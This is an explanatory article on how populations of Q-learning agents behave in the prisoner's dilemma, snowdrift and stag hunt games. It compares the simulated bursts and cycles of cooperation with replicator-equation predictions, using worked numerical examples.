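# Q-learning in well-mixed populations: oscillating cooperation and the problem of defining the state

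## Social dilemmas, well-mixed populations and Q-learning

Q-learning is a method of learning by trial and error. An agent estimates the value of each possible action, usually chooses the action with the highest estimate, and updates its estimates as it receives rewards. Its inventor designed it for a single agent in an environment with fixed rules. Physicists and game theorists have since studied populations of such agents in social dilemmas, which are games where everyone does better under mutual cooperation than under mutual defection, but individuals have a reason to defect. In some of these populations, cooperation repeatedly rises and collapses instead of settling at a fixed level. Such oscillations cannot occur under the standard equation for the same games.

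### Three games and their payoffs

Each game has two players and two moves, cooperate (C) and defect (D), so four payoffs describe it completely.

| Own move | Other cooperates | Other defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cooperate | R (reward) | S (sucker's payoff) |
| Defect | T (temptation) | P (punishment) |

The names come from the prisoner's dilemma, as *The strategy dynamics of collective systems* notes, but researchers use them for the other games too. A player can have two reasons to defect, greed and fear. Greed applies if T is larger than R, because defecting against a cooperator then gives a higher payoff than cooperating. Fear applies if P is larger than S, because cooperating with a defector then gives a lower payoff than defecting.

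In the prisoner's dilemma, both reasons to defect are present, and the payoffs are ordered T > R > P > S. In the usual story, police hold two gang members in separate cells, and each must decide whether to inform on the other. Defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does. Many authors add the condition 2R > T + S, so that two players cannot do better than steady cooperation by taking turns exploiting each other.

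The snowdrift game has greed without fear, meaning T > R > S > P. *Cheating is evolutionarily assimilated with cooperation in the continuous snowdrift game* (Sasaki and Okada, 2015) gives the example of a snowdrift on the front porch of an apartment building. Each resident would rather leave the shovelling to someone else, but if nobody else will do it, shovelling is better than staying indoors. The best reply is therefore to do the opposite of the other player. The game is also called chicken or hawk-dove.

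The stag hunt has payoffs R > T > P > S, so it involves fear but not greed. Two hunters can kill a stag only if both turn up. Each does best when both turn up and worst when turning up alone, so the best reply is to do the same as the other hunter.

| Game | Order | R | S | T | P |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prisoner's dilemma | T > R > P > S | 3 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Snowdrift | T > R > S > P | 3 | 0 | 4 | −1 |
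| Stag hunt | R > T > P > S | 5 | 1 | 4 | 2 |

The prisoner's dilemma numbers are those of Goll, Heitzig and Barfuss (2025), in *Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning*; the other two rows come from *Selfish optimization and collective learning in populations* (2021). (A fourth order, R > T > S > P, has neither greed nor fear. Game theorists call it the harmony game, and it poses no dilemma.)

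In *Oscillatory evolution of collective behavior in evolutionary games played with reinforcement learning*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) produce three games by varying one parameter, b. They fix R at 6 and P at 2, then set S = b and T = 6 + b. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when b = 1, a snowdrift game when b = 4, and a stag hunt when b = −1.

### What the replicator equation predicts

A well-mixed population has no neighbourhoods and no network: every agent is equally likely to meet every other. The chance of meeting a cooperator is then simply the share of cooperators in the population. Call that share x. The expected payoffs of a cooperator and a defector are

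π_C = xR + (1 − x)S

π_D = xT + (1 − x)P

The replicator equation turns these payoffs into a change in x. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) builds it up in steps. Let the next generation's share of cooperators equal the present share, multiplied by the fitness of cooperators and divided by the average fitness. Subtract the present share from both sides, and the change turns out to be proportional to the gap between the cooperators' fitness and the average. If the steps are small, a differential equation approximates them; Taylor and Jonker offered it in 1978. Sasaki and Okada write it without the division by average fitness, which affects the speed of change but not its direction:

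dx/dt = x(π_C − π̄), where π̄ = xπ_C + (1 − x)π_D

Putting in the payoffs gives

dx/dt = x(1 − x)[x(R − T) + (1 − x)(S − P)]

The factor x(1 − x) is zero only when everyone cooperates or everyone defects. Otherwise, x rises or falls according to the sign of the bracket, which equals π_C − π_D. The terms R − T and S − P in the bracket are the negatives of greed, T − R, and fear, P − S.

In the prisoner's dilemma both ingredients are negative, so cooperators earn less than defectors at every x, and defection spreads to the whole population from any starting point except full cooperation. With the matrix above, even when 90% of the population cooperates, a cooperator averages 2.7 and a defector 4.6. Once everyone defects, each player earns 1, compared with 3 under full cooperation.

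In the snowdrift game and the stag hunt the ingredients have opposite signs, and the bracket passes through zero once. To find where, set it to zero and solve for x:

x(R − T) = (1 − x)(P − S)

x[(P − S) + (R − T)] = P − S

x = (P − S) / ((P − S) + (R − T))

At this share cooperators and defectors earn the same. It is one half for both the snowdrift matrix, −1/(−1 − 1), and the stag hunt matrix, 1/(1 + 1), but only the snowdrift mixture is stable. If cooperators rise to 60% of the snowdrift population, they average 1.8 against the defectors' 2.0, so their share falls back. At 40% they average 1.2 against 1.0, and their share climbs. In the stag hunt, one half is a threshold, so the outcome depends on the starting share. At 60%, cooperators earn 3.4 against 3.2 and take over the population, while at 40% they earn 2.6 against 2.8 and die out. For the prisoner's dilemma matrix the formula gives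 −1, which is not a possible share, so no such mixture exists. Other matrices can give other shares. In the payoff family that Zhang and colleagues use, the snowdrift game with b = 4 has a stable mixture at one third, and the stag hunt with b = −1 has its threshold at three quarters.

The stable mixture in the snowdrift game is no triumph for cooperation. Everyone in it averages 1.5, half of what full cooperation would pay.

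None of the three predictions involves cycles, because the equation cannot produce them. It assigns a single direction of change to each value of x, but an oscillating x would have to pass through the same value both while rising and while falling. Zhang and colleagues likewise observe that in traditional evolutionary games with two actions, the cooperation level always reaches equilibrium, and that oscillation needs more than two actions.

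In *Reconciling ecology and evolutionary game theory or “When not to think cooperation”*, Tarnita and Traulsen (2025) describe the equation as still the most widely used in the field after half a century, but object to its assumption that payoffs from the game are the only source of differences in growth. If cooperators grow faster for some other reason, an apparent prisoner's dilemma can end in coexistence. This is a serious objection to using the equation as a baseline for organisms, but it has little force for simulated learners, whose only rewards are the payoffs of the game. How payoffs turn into behaviour matters more for these learners, and Q-learning differs considerably from the equation in this respect.

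### The Q-table and its update

Chris Watkins proposed Q-learning in his 1989 doctoral thesis. According to Royal Holloway, his university, the method was attractive because an agent could in principle learn the best course of action without first building a model of its environment.

The agent's knowledge sits in a Q-table, with one row for each state and one column for each action. A state is the information on which the agent conditions its choice, for example its own previous move, and a stateless learner has a single row. The entry Q(s, a) estimates the discounted future reward from taking action a in state s. When the agent takes that action, receives a reward r and arrives in a new state s′, it revises the entry:

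Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

The bracketed term is a fresh estimate of the Q-value, equal to the reward just received plus the discount factor γ times the highest entry in the new state's row (the maximum over possible next actions a′). The new Q-value is a weighted average of the old one and this estimate.

The learning rate α sets the weight of the newest experience. With α = 0.1, an entry keeps 90% of its old value at each revision, and about 35% of the original value is left after ten revisions. The discount factor γ, from 0 up to but not including 1, sets the weight of future payoffs. At γ = 0, only the present payoff counts. A payoff of r in every round forever has a Q-value of r/(1 − γ), so a steady 3 per round gives 30 at γ = 0.9, and Q-values can be much larger than any payoff in the game. Goll and colleagues mention that γ is commonly interpreted as the probability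 the agent assigns to the game continuing for another round.

Suppose an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma above with α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, and its state is its own previous move. Its table looks like this:

| State (own previous move) | Cooperate | Defect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cooperated | 10 | 12 |
| Defected | 11 | 9 |

The agent cooperated last time, so it uses the first row and defects, because the entry for defection (12) is higher than the entry for cooperation (10). The other player cooperates, so the agent earns 5 and moves to the state "defected", whose highest entry is 11. The fresh estimate is 5 + 0.9 × 11 = 14.9, and the new entry is 0.9 × 12 + 0.1 × 14.9 = 12.29. If the other player had defected, the reward would have been 1, the fresh estimate 10.9, and the new entry 11.89. The same action in the same state can therefore gain or lose value depending on what the other player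 does.

The other three entries do not change, so the estimate for an action the agent seldom takes may date from a time when the other players behaved quite differently.

### From Q-values to moves

An agent that always takes the action with the highest Q-value might never find out that another action has become better. There are two common ways to avoid this.

An ε-greedy agent picks an action at random with probability ε and otherwise takes the action with the highest Q-value. With two actions, half of the random picks are the higher-valued action, so at ε = 0.01 the agent takes the lower-valued action on average once in 200 moves.

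Boltzmann choice makes the probabilities depend smoothly on the Q-values:

probability of a in state s = exp(Q(s, a)/τ) / Σ exp(Q(s, b)/τ)

The sum runs over all the actions b. The temperature τ (usually written T, which here stands for temptation) sets how random the choice is. In the second row of the table, the values are 11 for cooperating and 9 for defecting. With these values, the agent cooperates with probability 0.88 at τ = 1, 0.60 at τ = 5, and almost 1 at τ = 0.2.

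The two rules differ most when the values are close. For example, if the value of cooperating falls from 9.1 to 8.9 while that of defecting stays at 9, an ε-greedy agent with ε = 0.01 goes from cooperating 99.5% of the time to 0.5%, while a Boltzmann agent with τ = 1 goes from 52.5% to 47.5%.

### When Q-learning is certain to succeed

The theory of Q-learning assumes a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule that gives the reward for each action in each state, and a rule that gives the probabilities of the next state. Reward and next state depend only on the current state and action, and the two rules never change, so the environment is stationary. Each action in each state then has a definite best achievable value, and a single learner's Q-values converge to these values with probability 1 under suitable conditions. Watkins and Peter Dayan published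 the first rigorous proof in 1992.

*Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory* (Zhang, 2025) gives a proof that Q-learning converges, checked by computer in the proof language Lean, which makes the conditions unusually explicit. The process must have finitely many states and actions, with fixed rewards and fixed transition probabilities. During learning, the agent must pick its actions by a fixed rule that keeps leading it back to every state-action pair. The learning rate must also shrink over time, roughly as a power of 1/t. Population models commonly break this last condition by keeping the learning rate α constant. In a stationary environment that does limited damage, since with noisy rewards the estimates keep fluctuating around the right values.

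The loss of stationarity is more serious. An independent Q-learner updates its Q-values from its own rewards and does not model the other agents, so it treats them as part of the environment. The reward for an action depends on what those agents do, and they are learning too. The same action in the same state can therefore bring a high reward at one time and a low one at another, so the environment lacks the fixed rules that the proof requires.

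Independent learners can still converge without the guarantee. The survey *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) says that they may not converge outside several special settings, though they can perform satisfactorily in practice. Predicting how a population of them will behave requires simulation or analysis of the particular model.

### Learning from one's own rewards, or copying others

Evolutionary game theory usually assumes that strategies spread by imitation. Sasaki and Okada's simulation, a typical example, picks two individuals at random and compares their payoffs. The one who earned less then copies the other with a probability proportional to the difference. The replicator equation also describes imitation when it is interpreted socially, with successful behaviour gaining followers instead of the offspring it gains in the biological interpretation.

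An imitator has to know what others do and what they earn, whereas a Q-learner needs only its own rewards and whatever information defines its state. Zheng, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm*, count this in favour of Q-learning as a model of people, who can often see what others do but not what they earn from it. The experimental evidence they cite is mixed. Imitation accounts for about 62% of strategic choices and leaves up to 38% unexplained, which is a reason to study both rules rather than discard imitation.

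Switching from imitation to Q-learning can reverse a result. In *Evolution of cooperation with Q-learning*, Ku, Ou and colleagues (2026) had agents play the prisoner's dilemma on networks where a few hubs have very many neighbours. Hubs sustained cooperation in earlier work with imitation, but with Q-learning they hardly cooperated at all, while agents with few neighbours still cooperated a fair amount. The learning rule may not be the only cause, because the state in this model is the number of cooperating neighbours, so hubs also have a far larger table to fill. The result also may not apply directly to well-mixed populations, which have no hubs. Still, it would be rash to assume that findings about imitators hold for learners.

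Imitation can spread only behaviour that somebody already shows, so a replicator population without cooperators stays without them. An exploring Q-learner still tries cooperation from time to time, whatever the others do. The share of cooperators is enough to predict how a replicator population will change, but not how a population of Q-learners will, even though some researchers approximate Q-learners with replicator-type equations. Two agents that both defect today may have very different Q-tables, and one of them may switch to cooperation after a single bad payoff. The same cooperation level can therefore be rising at one time and falling at another.

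## Bursts of cooperation among 10,000 Q-learners in the snowdrift game

In a 2019 model, published in *Nonlinear Dynamics* in 2020, Zhang and colleagues put 10,000 Q-learners into one well-mixed population. In some snowdrift games, cooperation stays near the level that replicator dynamics predict for a while, rises sharply, falls back, and repeats this cycle at regular intervals.

### One round of the model

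In each round, the simulation picks one agent at random as the initiator, which plays a single move against all 9,999 others. The initiator's state is the move it made the last time it was the initiator, so its Q-table has two rows and two columns. It chooses its move by the ε-greedy rule.

Each of the other agents, called participants, makes the move with the higher Q-value in the Q-table row for its current state. Participants never explore or update their tables or states. After the 9,999 games, the initiator uses its average payoff as the reward to update the one Q-table entry it used, and its latest move becomes its new state. All Q-values start at zero, and the initial states are random.

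Zhang and colleagues justify the unequal roles by saying that initiators actively look for higher rewards, while participants are only passively involved. In effect, the agents take turns learning, since each becomes an initiator sooner or later. The averaging removes the luck of meeting a good or bad opponent, so an initiator's reward depends only on its own move and the share of cooperators among the rest.

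Time is measured in Monte Carlo steps of 10,000 rounds each. An agent initiates one round per step on average, but initiators are chosen at random, so roughly 37% of agents initiate none in a given step. The cooperation level is the fraction of initiators that cooperate during a step.

The payoffs are the family from the previous section, with R = 6, S = b, T = 6 + b and P = 2. At b = 4, the formula for the equilibrium share gives

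x = (2 − 4) / ((2 − 4) + (6 − 10)) = 1/3

When one third of the population cooperates, cooperating and defecting both earn 4.67. For general b, the equilibrium share of cooperators is (b − 2)/(2b − 2), which rises from 0 at b = 2 to 40% at b = 6, the two ends of the snowdrift range. Defectors therefore outnumber cooperators at every snowdrift equilibrium in this family of games, and the explanation of the bursts depends on this majority.

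### Average cooperation

Zhang and colleagues first compared long-run average cooperation with the replicator equation's prediction across the whole range of b, varying the learning parameters one at a time around α = γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.02. The two were close in almost all cases, even though the agents know nothing about anyone else's payoffs.

In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation decays to ε/2, or 1% at ε = 0.02. Every agent prefers to defect, so the only cooperation left comes from exploration, where half of the random moves are cooperative. At b = 1.5 and γ = 0.9, a steady defector earns 2 per round, so its Q-value for defecting settles at 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20. Cooperating once earns 1.5 and then returns the agent to defecting, so the Q-value for cooperating is 1.5 + 0.9 × 20 = 19.5, which is lower by the 0.5 the agent gives up in that one round.

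Some Q-table entries converge more slowly than others. A habitual defector updates its entry for cooperating after a cooperation only when it chooses the action its table ranks lower twice in a row, which happens about once in 10,000 turns. In the simulation, this entry was the last to converge.

The stag hunt has two stable outcomes, as under the replicator equation, but the starting share alone does not select between them, because the initial Q-tables matter too. In one test, Zhang and colleagues gave every agent a settled habit and low initial Q-values, so that only the starting share could decide. The threshold was 55.5%. A population that started at 56% went to cooperation, and one that started at 55% went to defection. (The supplement prints b = 8 for this test, but the threshold fits b = −8.)

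The averages in the learning population are slightly above the replicator prediction. Exploration partly explains this, because random moves pull any share below one half towards one half. With an equilibrium share of one sixth and ε = 0.02, exploration adds less than a percentage point. In the snowdrift games the difference is larger and also depends on α and γ, for reasons visible in the time series.

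### The bursts

In a typical cycle, cooperation stays near the equilibrium share for a while, increases rapidly and then relaxes to where it was. The surges go only upwards, so they raise the average. The learning parameters change their timing and size:

| Parameter raised | Period | Amplitude |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Learning rate α | shorter | smaller |
| Discount factor γ | longer | larger |
| Exploration rate ε | shorter | larger |

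At γ = 0, noise hides any oscillation.

The bursts also depend on the game. With α = γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.02, they shrink as b rises and disappear above b = 3.24. At these settings, bursts occur in a game with b = 2.5, whose equilibrium is one sixth, but not in the game with b = 4, whose equilibrium is one third.

Zhang and colleagues then used payoffs outside their earlier family, fixing R = 6, T = 7 and P = 2 while varying S. This is still a snowdrift game, but its equilibrium share can now exceed one half.

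| S | Cooperators at equilibrium | Behaviour of the population |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2.1 | 9% | regular bursts |
| 2.2 | 17% | regular bursts |
| 3.0 | 50% | oscillation fades away |
| 3.2 | 55% | oscillation fades away |
| 3.5 | 60% | irregular oscillation |
| 5.0 | 75% | irregular oscillation |
| 5.5 | 78% | irregular oscillation |

The pattern changes character around one half, where cooperators stop being the minority.

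Another game, with R = 0, S = 3, T = 5 and P = 2, also has a stable mixture in which one sixth of the population cooperates. It is not a snowdrift game, because mutual cooperation pays less than any other outcome. Cooperation settled without oscillating in this game, whereas the snowdrift game at b = 2.5 had bursts with the same equilibrium share and learning parameters. This result and the disappearance of the bursts above b = 3.24 both contradict a claim in the paper's introduction that periodic oscillation is ubiquitous wherever the only equilibrium is a mixture.

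Zhang and colleagues also had the learners play rock-paper-scissors, with a payoff of 1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −b₁ for a loss. The replicator equation predicts that the three moves settle at one third each if b₁ is below 1, cycle forever if b₁ is exactly 1, and swing ever more widely if b₁ is larger. At b₁ = 0.7, the learners stayed near one third, apart from small irregular bursts. At b₁ = 1 they oscillated, though the swings sometimes almost vanished, and at b₁ = 2 the swings were large throughout. Apart from the bursts, these results follow the replicator prediction fairly closely, so they do little to explain why learners would oscillate in a snowdrift game, where the equation rules out cycles.

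### Three habits and how exploration undoes them

To explain the bursts, Zhang and colleagues begin with a single learner in a fixed environment, where it earns r_c whenever it cooperates and r_d whenever it defects. If it always follows its Q-table, it ends up cooperating every time, defecting every time, or alternating between the two.

These habits follow from using an agent's own last move as its state. Its table gives a preferred move for each state. An agent that prefers to cooperate after cooperating keeps cooperating, and one that prefers to defect after defecting keeps defecting. An agent that prefers the opposite of its last move in both states alternates. If it instead prefers to repeat its last move in both states, it can have either steady habit, and one exploratory move can switch it from one to the other without any change in its preferences.

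While an agent follows a steady habit, the Q-value of its usual move approaches a fixed level. Each update multiplies the remaining distance by 1 − α(1 − γ). At α = γ = 0.9 that is 0.91, so half the distance is gone after about seven updates. At α = 0.1 the factor is 0.99 and halving takes about 69. This matches the simulations, in which a higher α or a lower γ shortened the cycle. (One sentence in the paper's main text has a large α slowing the process down, but the formula in the supplement gives the opposite.)

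Agents break habits by exploring. With probability ε/2, or one turn in 100 at ε = 0.02, an agent plays the opposite of the move its table prescribes and updates the entry for that neglected move. If that entry becomes larger than the entry for the usual move, the agent's habit changes.

Suppose γ = 0.9, cooperation always earns 3.2 and defection always earns 3.3. A habitual cooperator's entry for cooperating settles at 3.2/(1 − 0.9) = 32. If the agent now and then defects once and goes straight back, its entry for defecting heads for 3.3 + 0.9 × 32 = 32.1, which is higher, so the agent starts to defect after cooperating. The same calculation for the other habits gives:

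| Habit | Q-value of the usual move | Q-value of the other move after repeated trials |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always cooperate | 32.00 | 32.10 |
| Alternate (choosing after a defection) | 32.47 | 32.53 |
| Always defect | 33.00 | 32.90 |

Exploration turns cooperators into alternators and alternators into defectors, but it leaves defectors unchanged. The lone learner therefore eventually settles on the move with the higher payoff, as expected from Q-learning theory for a stationary environment.

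However, the two Q-values in a row, both around 32, differ by a tenth or less, because the gap between them is proportional to the gap between the two rewards. If cooperating and defecting earn the same, the Q-values converge and any agent's habit can change.

### From a tie to a cascade

At a mixed equilibrium, cooperating and defecting earn the same reward, so the agents' habits weaken the longer the population stays there. Zhang and colleagues describe the agents' beliefs as becoming fragile during this quiet stage. The next stage depends on how the rewards respond to a small change in the share of cooperators.

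In the snowdrift game with b = 2.5, a cooperator earns 2.5 + 3.5x and a defector earns 2 + 6.5x, where x is the share of cooperators. At x = 1/6 both earn 3.08, and with α = γ = 0.9 all Q-values drift towards 30.83.

If the share of cooperators happens to fall, the rewards for both moves fall, and the reward for defecting falls faster. Agents that follow their Q-tables then earn less from their usual move. Most of these agents are defectors, and defectors lose more, so more agents switch from defection to cooperation than the other way around, and the share of cooperators recovers.

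If the share of cooperators rises to 20%, for example, a cooperator earns 3.2 and a defector 3.3. Defecting is now the better move, and under the replicator equation the share would fall back. A Q-learner, however, compares a new reward with an old estimate. If a defector tries cooperating at this point, its new estimate is 3.2 + 0.9 × 30.83 = 30.95, and its entry for cooperating rises to 30.94. Its entry for defecting is still 30.83, from before the rise. Cooperation now has the higher value in that row of its table, but only because the agent happened to try it after the rewards for both moves had risen.

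A cooperator that tries defection at the same moment gets an even higher reward and may switch the other way. But defectors outnumber cooperators four to one, so about 80 of the roughly 100 initiators that act against their Q-tables in each Monte Carlo step are defectors trying cooperation. On this argument, more agents switch to cooperation than to defection, and the share of cooperators rises further. Both rewards then rise again, which makes still more old estimates out of date and continues the cascade.

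The surge also causes its own end. As the share of cooperators rises, they earn more than they used to, which strengthens their new habit. But defectors earn even more, and the difference grows with the share, from 0.1 at 20% to 1.0 if half the population cooperates. The larger the difference, the faster exploration undoes the habit. Cooperators become alternators and then defectors, until the share is back near one sixth and cooperators and defectors earn the same again.

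This account explains why the other game with an equilibrium of one sixth has no bursts. In that game, a cooperator's reward is 3 − 3x, where x is the share of cooperators, so it falls as more agents cooperate. If the share rises to 20%, a defector that tries cooperation earns 2.4, compared with 2.5 at equilibrium, and has no reason to continue. A cascade can occur only if both rewards rise with the share of cooperators, as they do in the snowdrift game.

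It also explains the effect of the exploration rate. When agents explore more, more defectors try cooperation while rewards are rising, so cooperation rises faster. Afterwards, more cooperators try defection, which shortens the decline.

### Weak points in the explanation

The argument is plausible but qualitative. Zhang and colleagues compare two flows of agents by the size of the groups they come from, without calculating the rate of either flow. At the decisive step, they write only that the flow towards cooperation is "potentially" the larger. They also give no formula for the period or height of a burst.

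One difficulty is timing. The defector in the example switched because its entry for defecting dated from before the rise. If it had defected even once since then, that entry would have been 31.03, above the 30.94 from a trial of cooperation, and it would have kept defecting. Agents act about once per Monte Carlo step and go against their tables only once in 100 turns, so most defectors will have updated the entry for defecting before they try cooperating. The cascade can run as described only if rewards rise too fast for these routine updates to keep up, or if many agents have tables that favour repeating whichever move they made last, so that a single trial is enough to switch them. Counting the switches of each kind during a surge would show which explanation is right.

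The point at which the bursts stop is also unexplained. If they depend on defectors outnumbering cooperators, they should weaken as the equilibrium share of cooperators approaches one half. The results for the games with T = 7 fit this, though they include no equilibrium between 17% and 50%. In the original family, however, the bursts are gone above b = 3.24, where the equilibrium share is only about 28% and defectors still outnumber cooperators by more than two to one. The 3.24 threshold comes from the simulations and cannot be derived from the counting argument. The argument implies that something should change above one half, but it does not predict the irregular oscillation seen there.

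Zhang and colleagues tried to replace the simulation with equations. They gave the whole population one average Q-table and calculated how it and the cooperation level change from round to round. In the prisoner's dilemma, this gave the correct final cooperation level and Q-values, because all the agents end up with the same table. Before that point, the calculated curve differed from the simulated one.

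The method failed for games with a single mixed equilibrium. It always gave a final cooperation level of 50%, whether the equilibrium was 17% (the snowdrift game at b = 2.5) or 42% (b = 7.5). One average table has only one preferred move in each state, so it cannot represent a population in which most agents prefer to defect and a minority prefers to cooperate. The bursts depend on this difference between agents. Later population equations avoid the problem by tracking the distribution of Q-values.

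The choice of state may also contribute to the bursts. An agent that sees only its own last move cannot tell whether cooperation among the others is rising or falling. Zheng and colleagues, two of whom helped build the 2019 model, now think that such states contain too little information, and that this caused large fluctuations in early studies of the minority game, where agents do best by choosing the less popular option.

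### Related experiments

No independent team appears to have repeated the snowdrift experiment in a well-mixed population. The nearest follow-up, *Understanding collective behaviors in reinforcement learning evolutionary games via a belief-based formalization* (2020), is theoretical. It restates the explanation in terms of switches in belief and the habits that follow from them. It also estimates how many agents have each habit at a strictly stable point, using the principle of maximum entropy, which means choosing the distribution that assumes the least beyond the known constraints. The estimates agree with simulations, but they don't cover the bursts, which occur where stability fails.

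In *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026) derive conditions under which ε-greedy learners gather where cooperating and defecting have equal Q-values, even though defecting always pays more. This supports the idea that near-ties in Q-values can keep a population in a state that payoffs alone would not sustain, but their population stays at the tie instead of leaving it in bursts.

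*Optimal coordination of resources* (2023) describes behaviour closer to the snowdrift game's sequence of quiet and collapse. Its Q-learners compete for a resource and fall into a repeating pattern in which each agent clearly prefers one action in each state. The pattern later breaks down and the population rearranges itself. However, this happens with almost no exploration and ends once the agents find a stable pattern, whereas the snowdrift bursts keep returning. In *Self organizing optimization and phase transition in reinforcement learning minority game system*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues also analyse how learners move between habits and identify the parameters at which the population oscillates with a period of two.

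The same game gives a very different result on a lattice. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of anti-coordinated patterns in snowdrift game by reinforcement learning*, again used 10,000 Q-learners, but each played only with its four, six or eight nearest neighbours. The agents formed domains where cooperators and defectors alternated in a regular pattern, and the cooperation level hardly changed over certain ranges of the payoffs.

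The payoffs on the four-neighbour lattice may explain why these domains last. With R = 1, S = 1 − b, T = 1 + b and P = 0, where b lies between 0 and 1, a cooperator surrounded by defectors earns 1 − b per game and would earn nothing by defecting. A defector surrounded by cooperators earns 1 + b and would earn 1 by cooperating. Every agent in such a domain earns strictly more by keeping to its move, so its Q-values do not drift together as they do at the well-mixed equilibrium. This is consistent with the view that the tie makes habits fragile, but it cannot confirm that view, because Ding and colleagues also let all agents act and learn at the same time and included the number of cooperating neighbours in the state.

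## Cycles in a prisoner's dilemma population that learns without states

The bursts in the snowdrift game start from a mixture in which cooperating and defecting yield the same payoff. The prisoner's dilemma has no such mixture, and the learners of Zhang and colleagues stopped cooperating in it except when they moved at random. Di, Guan and colleagues (2024), in *The Emergence of Cooperation in the well-mixed Prisoner's Dilemma*, nevertheless found large, regular cycles of cooperation in a well-mixed population of 10,000 learners. Their agents are simpler than those in the snowdrift model because they have no states and ignore future payoffs.

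### Two running averages

Each agent keeps two numbers, an estimate of what cooperating pays and an estimate of what defecting pays. After making move a and earning r, it revises the estimate for that move:

Q(a) ← Q(a) + α[r − Q(a)]

The estimate for the other move does not change. Di and colleagues call this learning rule experiential decision-making and describe it as a combination of Q-learning and the multi-armed bandit, a standard problem in which a learner repeatedly chooses between options with unknown payoffs. The rule is the same as Q-learning with a single state and γ = 0. They dropped the state because they object to treating an agent's own move as the state of its environment.

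The payoffs are R = 1, P = 0, T = b and S = −c, with b above 1 and c at or above 0. Greed is therefore b − 1, and fear is c. If a share x of the population cooperates and an agent plays against everyone, its average payoff is

cooperating: x − c(1 − x)

defecting: bx

At the start, half the agents cooperate and all estimates are zero. In each step, every agent plays against n randomly chosen opponents, where n can be as large as the whole remaining population. All agents then update at the same time and choose their next moves by the ε-greedy rule, with ε typically between 1% and 5%. (One caption has the agents taking turns within a step, but the text specifies synchronised updating for the simulations.)

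This worked example uses b = 1.2, c = 0, α = 0.5 and ε = 0.05, which are illustrative values and do not come from a particular run. In this example, 72% of the population cooperates, so the payoff is 0.72 for cooperating and 0.864 for defecting. One agent starts with both estimates at 0.10.

| Move | Payoff | Estimate for cooperating | Estimate for defecting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (start) | | 0.100 | 0.100 |
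| Cooperate | 0.720 | 0.410 | 0.100 |
| Cooperate | 0.720 | 0.565 | 0.100 |
| Defect, by exploration | 0.864 | 0.565 | 0.482 |
| Cooperate | 0.720 | 0.643 | 0.482 |

The agent goes back to cooperating even though defecting has just earned it a higher payoff than cooperating ever did. Its estimate of the value of defecting dates from a time when defecting earned less, and one high payoff does not raise that estimate above the one for cooperating.

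### One cycle in detail

Di and colleagues examine a cycle that runs from step 3019 to step 3136. At step 3019, the share of cooperators jumps to 72%. It stays roughly level for a while, then declines, slowly at first and then quickly. A disordered period of low cooperation follows, until another jump starts the next cycle.

Just before the jump, most agents have nearly equal estimates for the two moves. The move an agent happens to make during the jump earns far more than the agent expected, so the agent comes to prefer it. This divides the population into cooperators and defectors, although all agents follow the same rule.

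Defectors earn more than cooperators from then on, but cooperators are slow to find out. They update their estimate for cooperating at almost every step and their estimate for defecting only when they explore. In the example, a cooperator defects on average once in 40 steps. Its first trial raised the estimate for defecting to 0.482, and a second would raise it to 0.673. Only a third, which takes it to 0.769, would lift it above the 0.72 that cooperating pays. Three trials take 120 steps on average if the share of cooperators does not change, but about a fifth of cooperators would have had three within 60 steps. The individual histories in the simulation differ in the same way. Of two agents that started the cycle as cooperators, one turned to defection during the level period and the other kept cooperating until the disorder. (The equations in the paper use ε instead of ε/2 for the rate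 of these trials, but this only affects the timing.)

The first agents to switch to defecting make it easier for others to follow. If the share of cooperators in the example drops to 60%, the payoff for cooperating drops to 0.60, and the estimate for cooperating soon follows. An agent that has tried defecting twice has an estimate of 0.673 for it and switches without a third trial. Once the share of cooperators falls to 48%, one trial is enough.

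Falling cooperation also lowers the payoff for defecting. Suppose only 10% of agents cooperate, so cooperating earns 0.10 and defecting 0.12, and an agent still has estimates of 0.45 and 0.50 from when cooperation was more common. It defects, and its estimate for defecting falls to 0.31. Cooperating now has the higher estimate, so the agent cooperates, and that estimate falls to 0.275. Each move lowers its own estimate, so the agent switches back and forth while both estimates fall.

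Di and colleagues measure the disorder by the gap between each agent's two estimates. When the disordered period began, the gap averaged 0.15 with a standard deviation of 0.13, which means many agents still had a clear preference. Both figures then fell to nearly zero before cooperation returned, and the same happened in every cycle over 3,000 steps.

### How cooperation returns

Suppose only 2.5% of the population cooperates, which is what exploration alone produces at ε = 0.05. Defecting then yields a payoff of 0.030 and cooperating yields 0.025. Consider an agent whose estimates are 0.050 for defecting and 0.038 for cooperating. It defects twice more, which lowers its estimate for defecting to 0.040 and then to 0.035. Cooperating now has the higher estimate, so the agent switches to it.

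If an agent is the only one to switch to cooperating, it earns 0.025, its estimate for cooperating drops to 0.032, and it returns to defecting. But if most of the population switches in the same step and the share of cooperators jumps to 72%, the agent earns 0.72, its estimate for cooperating rises to 0.379, and it keeps cooperating.

Di and colleagues attribute the jump to a synchronised switch of this kind. Smaller switches happen during the disordered period but collapse because too few agents take part. The size of a jump and the set of agents that become cooperators are random.

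They do not explain why so many agents switch in the same step. A likely reason is that everyone who makes the same move against the whole population earns almost the same payoff. Defectors' estimates for defecting therefore converge, and with α = 0.5 the differences between them halve at each step. As these estimates fall together, many can drop below the agents' estimates for cooperating at about the same time.

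### The threshold number of opponents

The population oscillates only if each agent faces a minimum number of opponents per step. Below this threshold, cooperation almost disappears. Di and colleagues show the threshold in a graph but give no value for it in the text. They explain it by the law of large numbers. An agent's payoff depends on the share of cooperators among its opponents, and the more opponents it has, the closer this share is likely to be to the share in the population. With enough opponents, an agent's own payoff therefore gives it information about the whole population. In support, they found no correlation between agents' payoffs and the cooperation level below the threshold, and a growing correlation above it.

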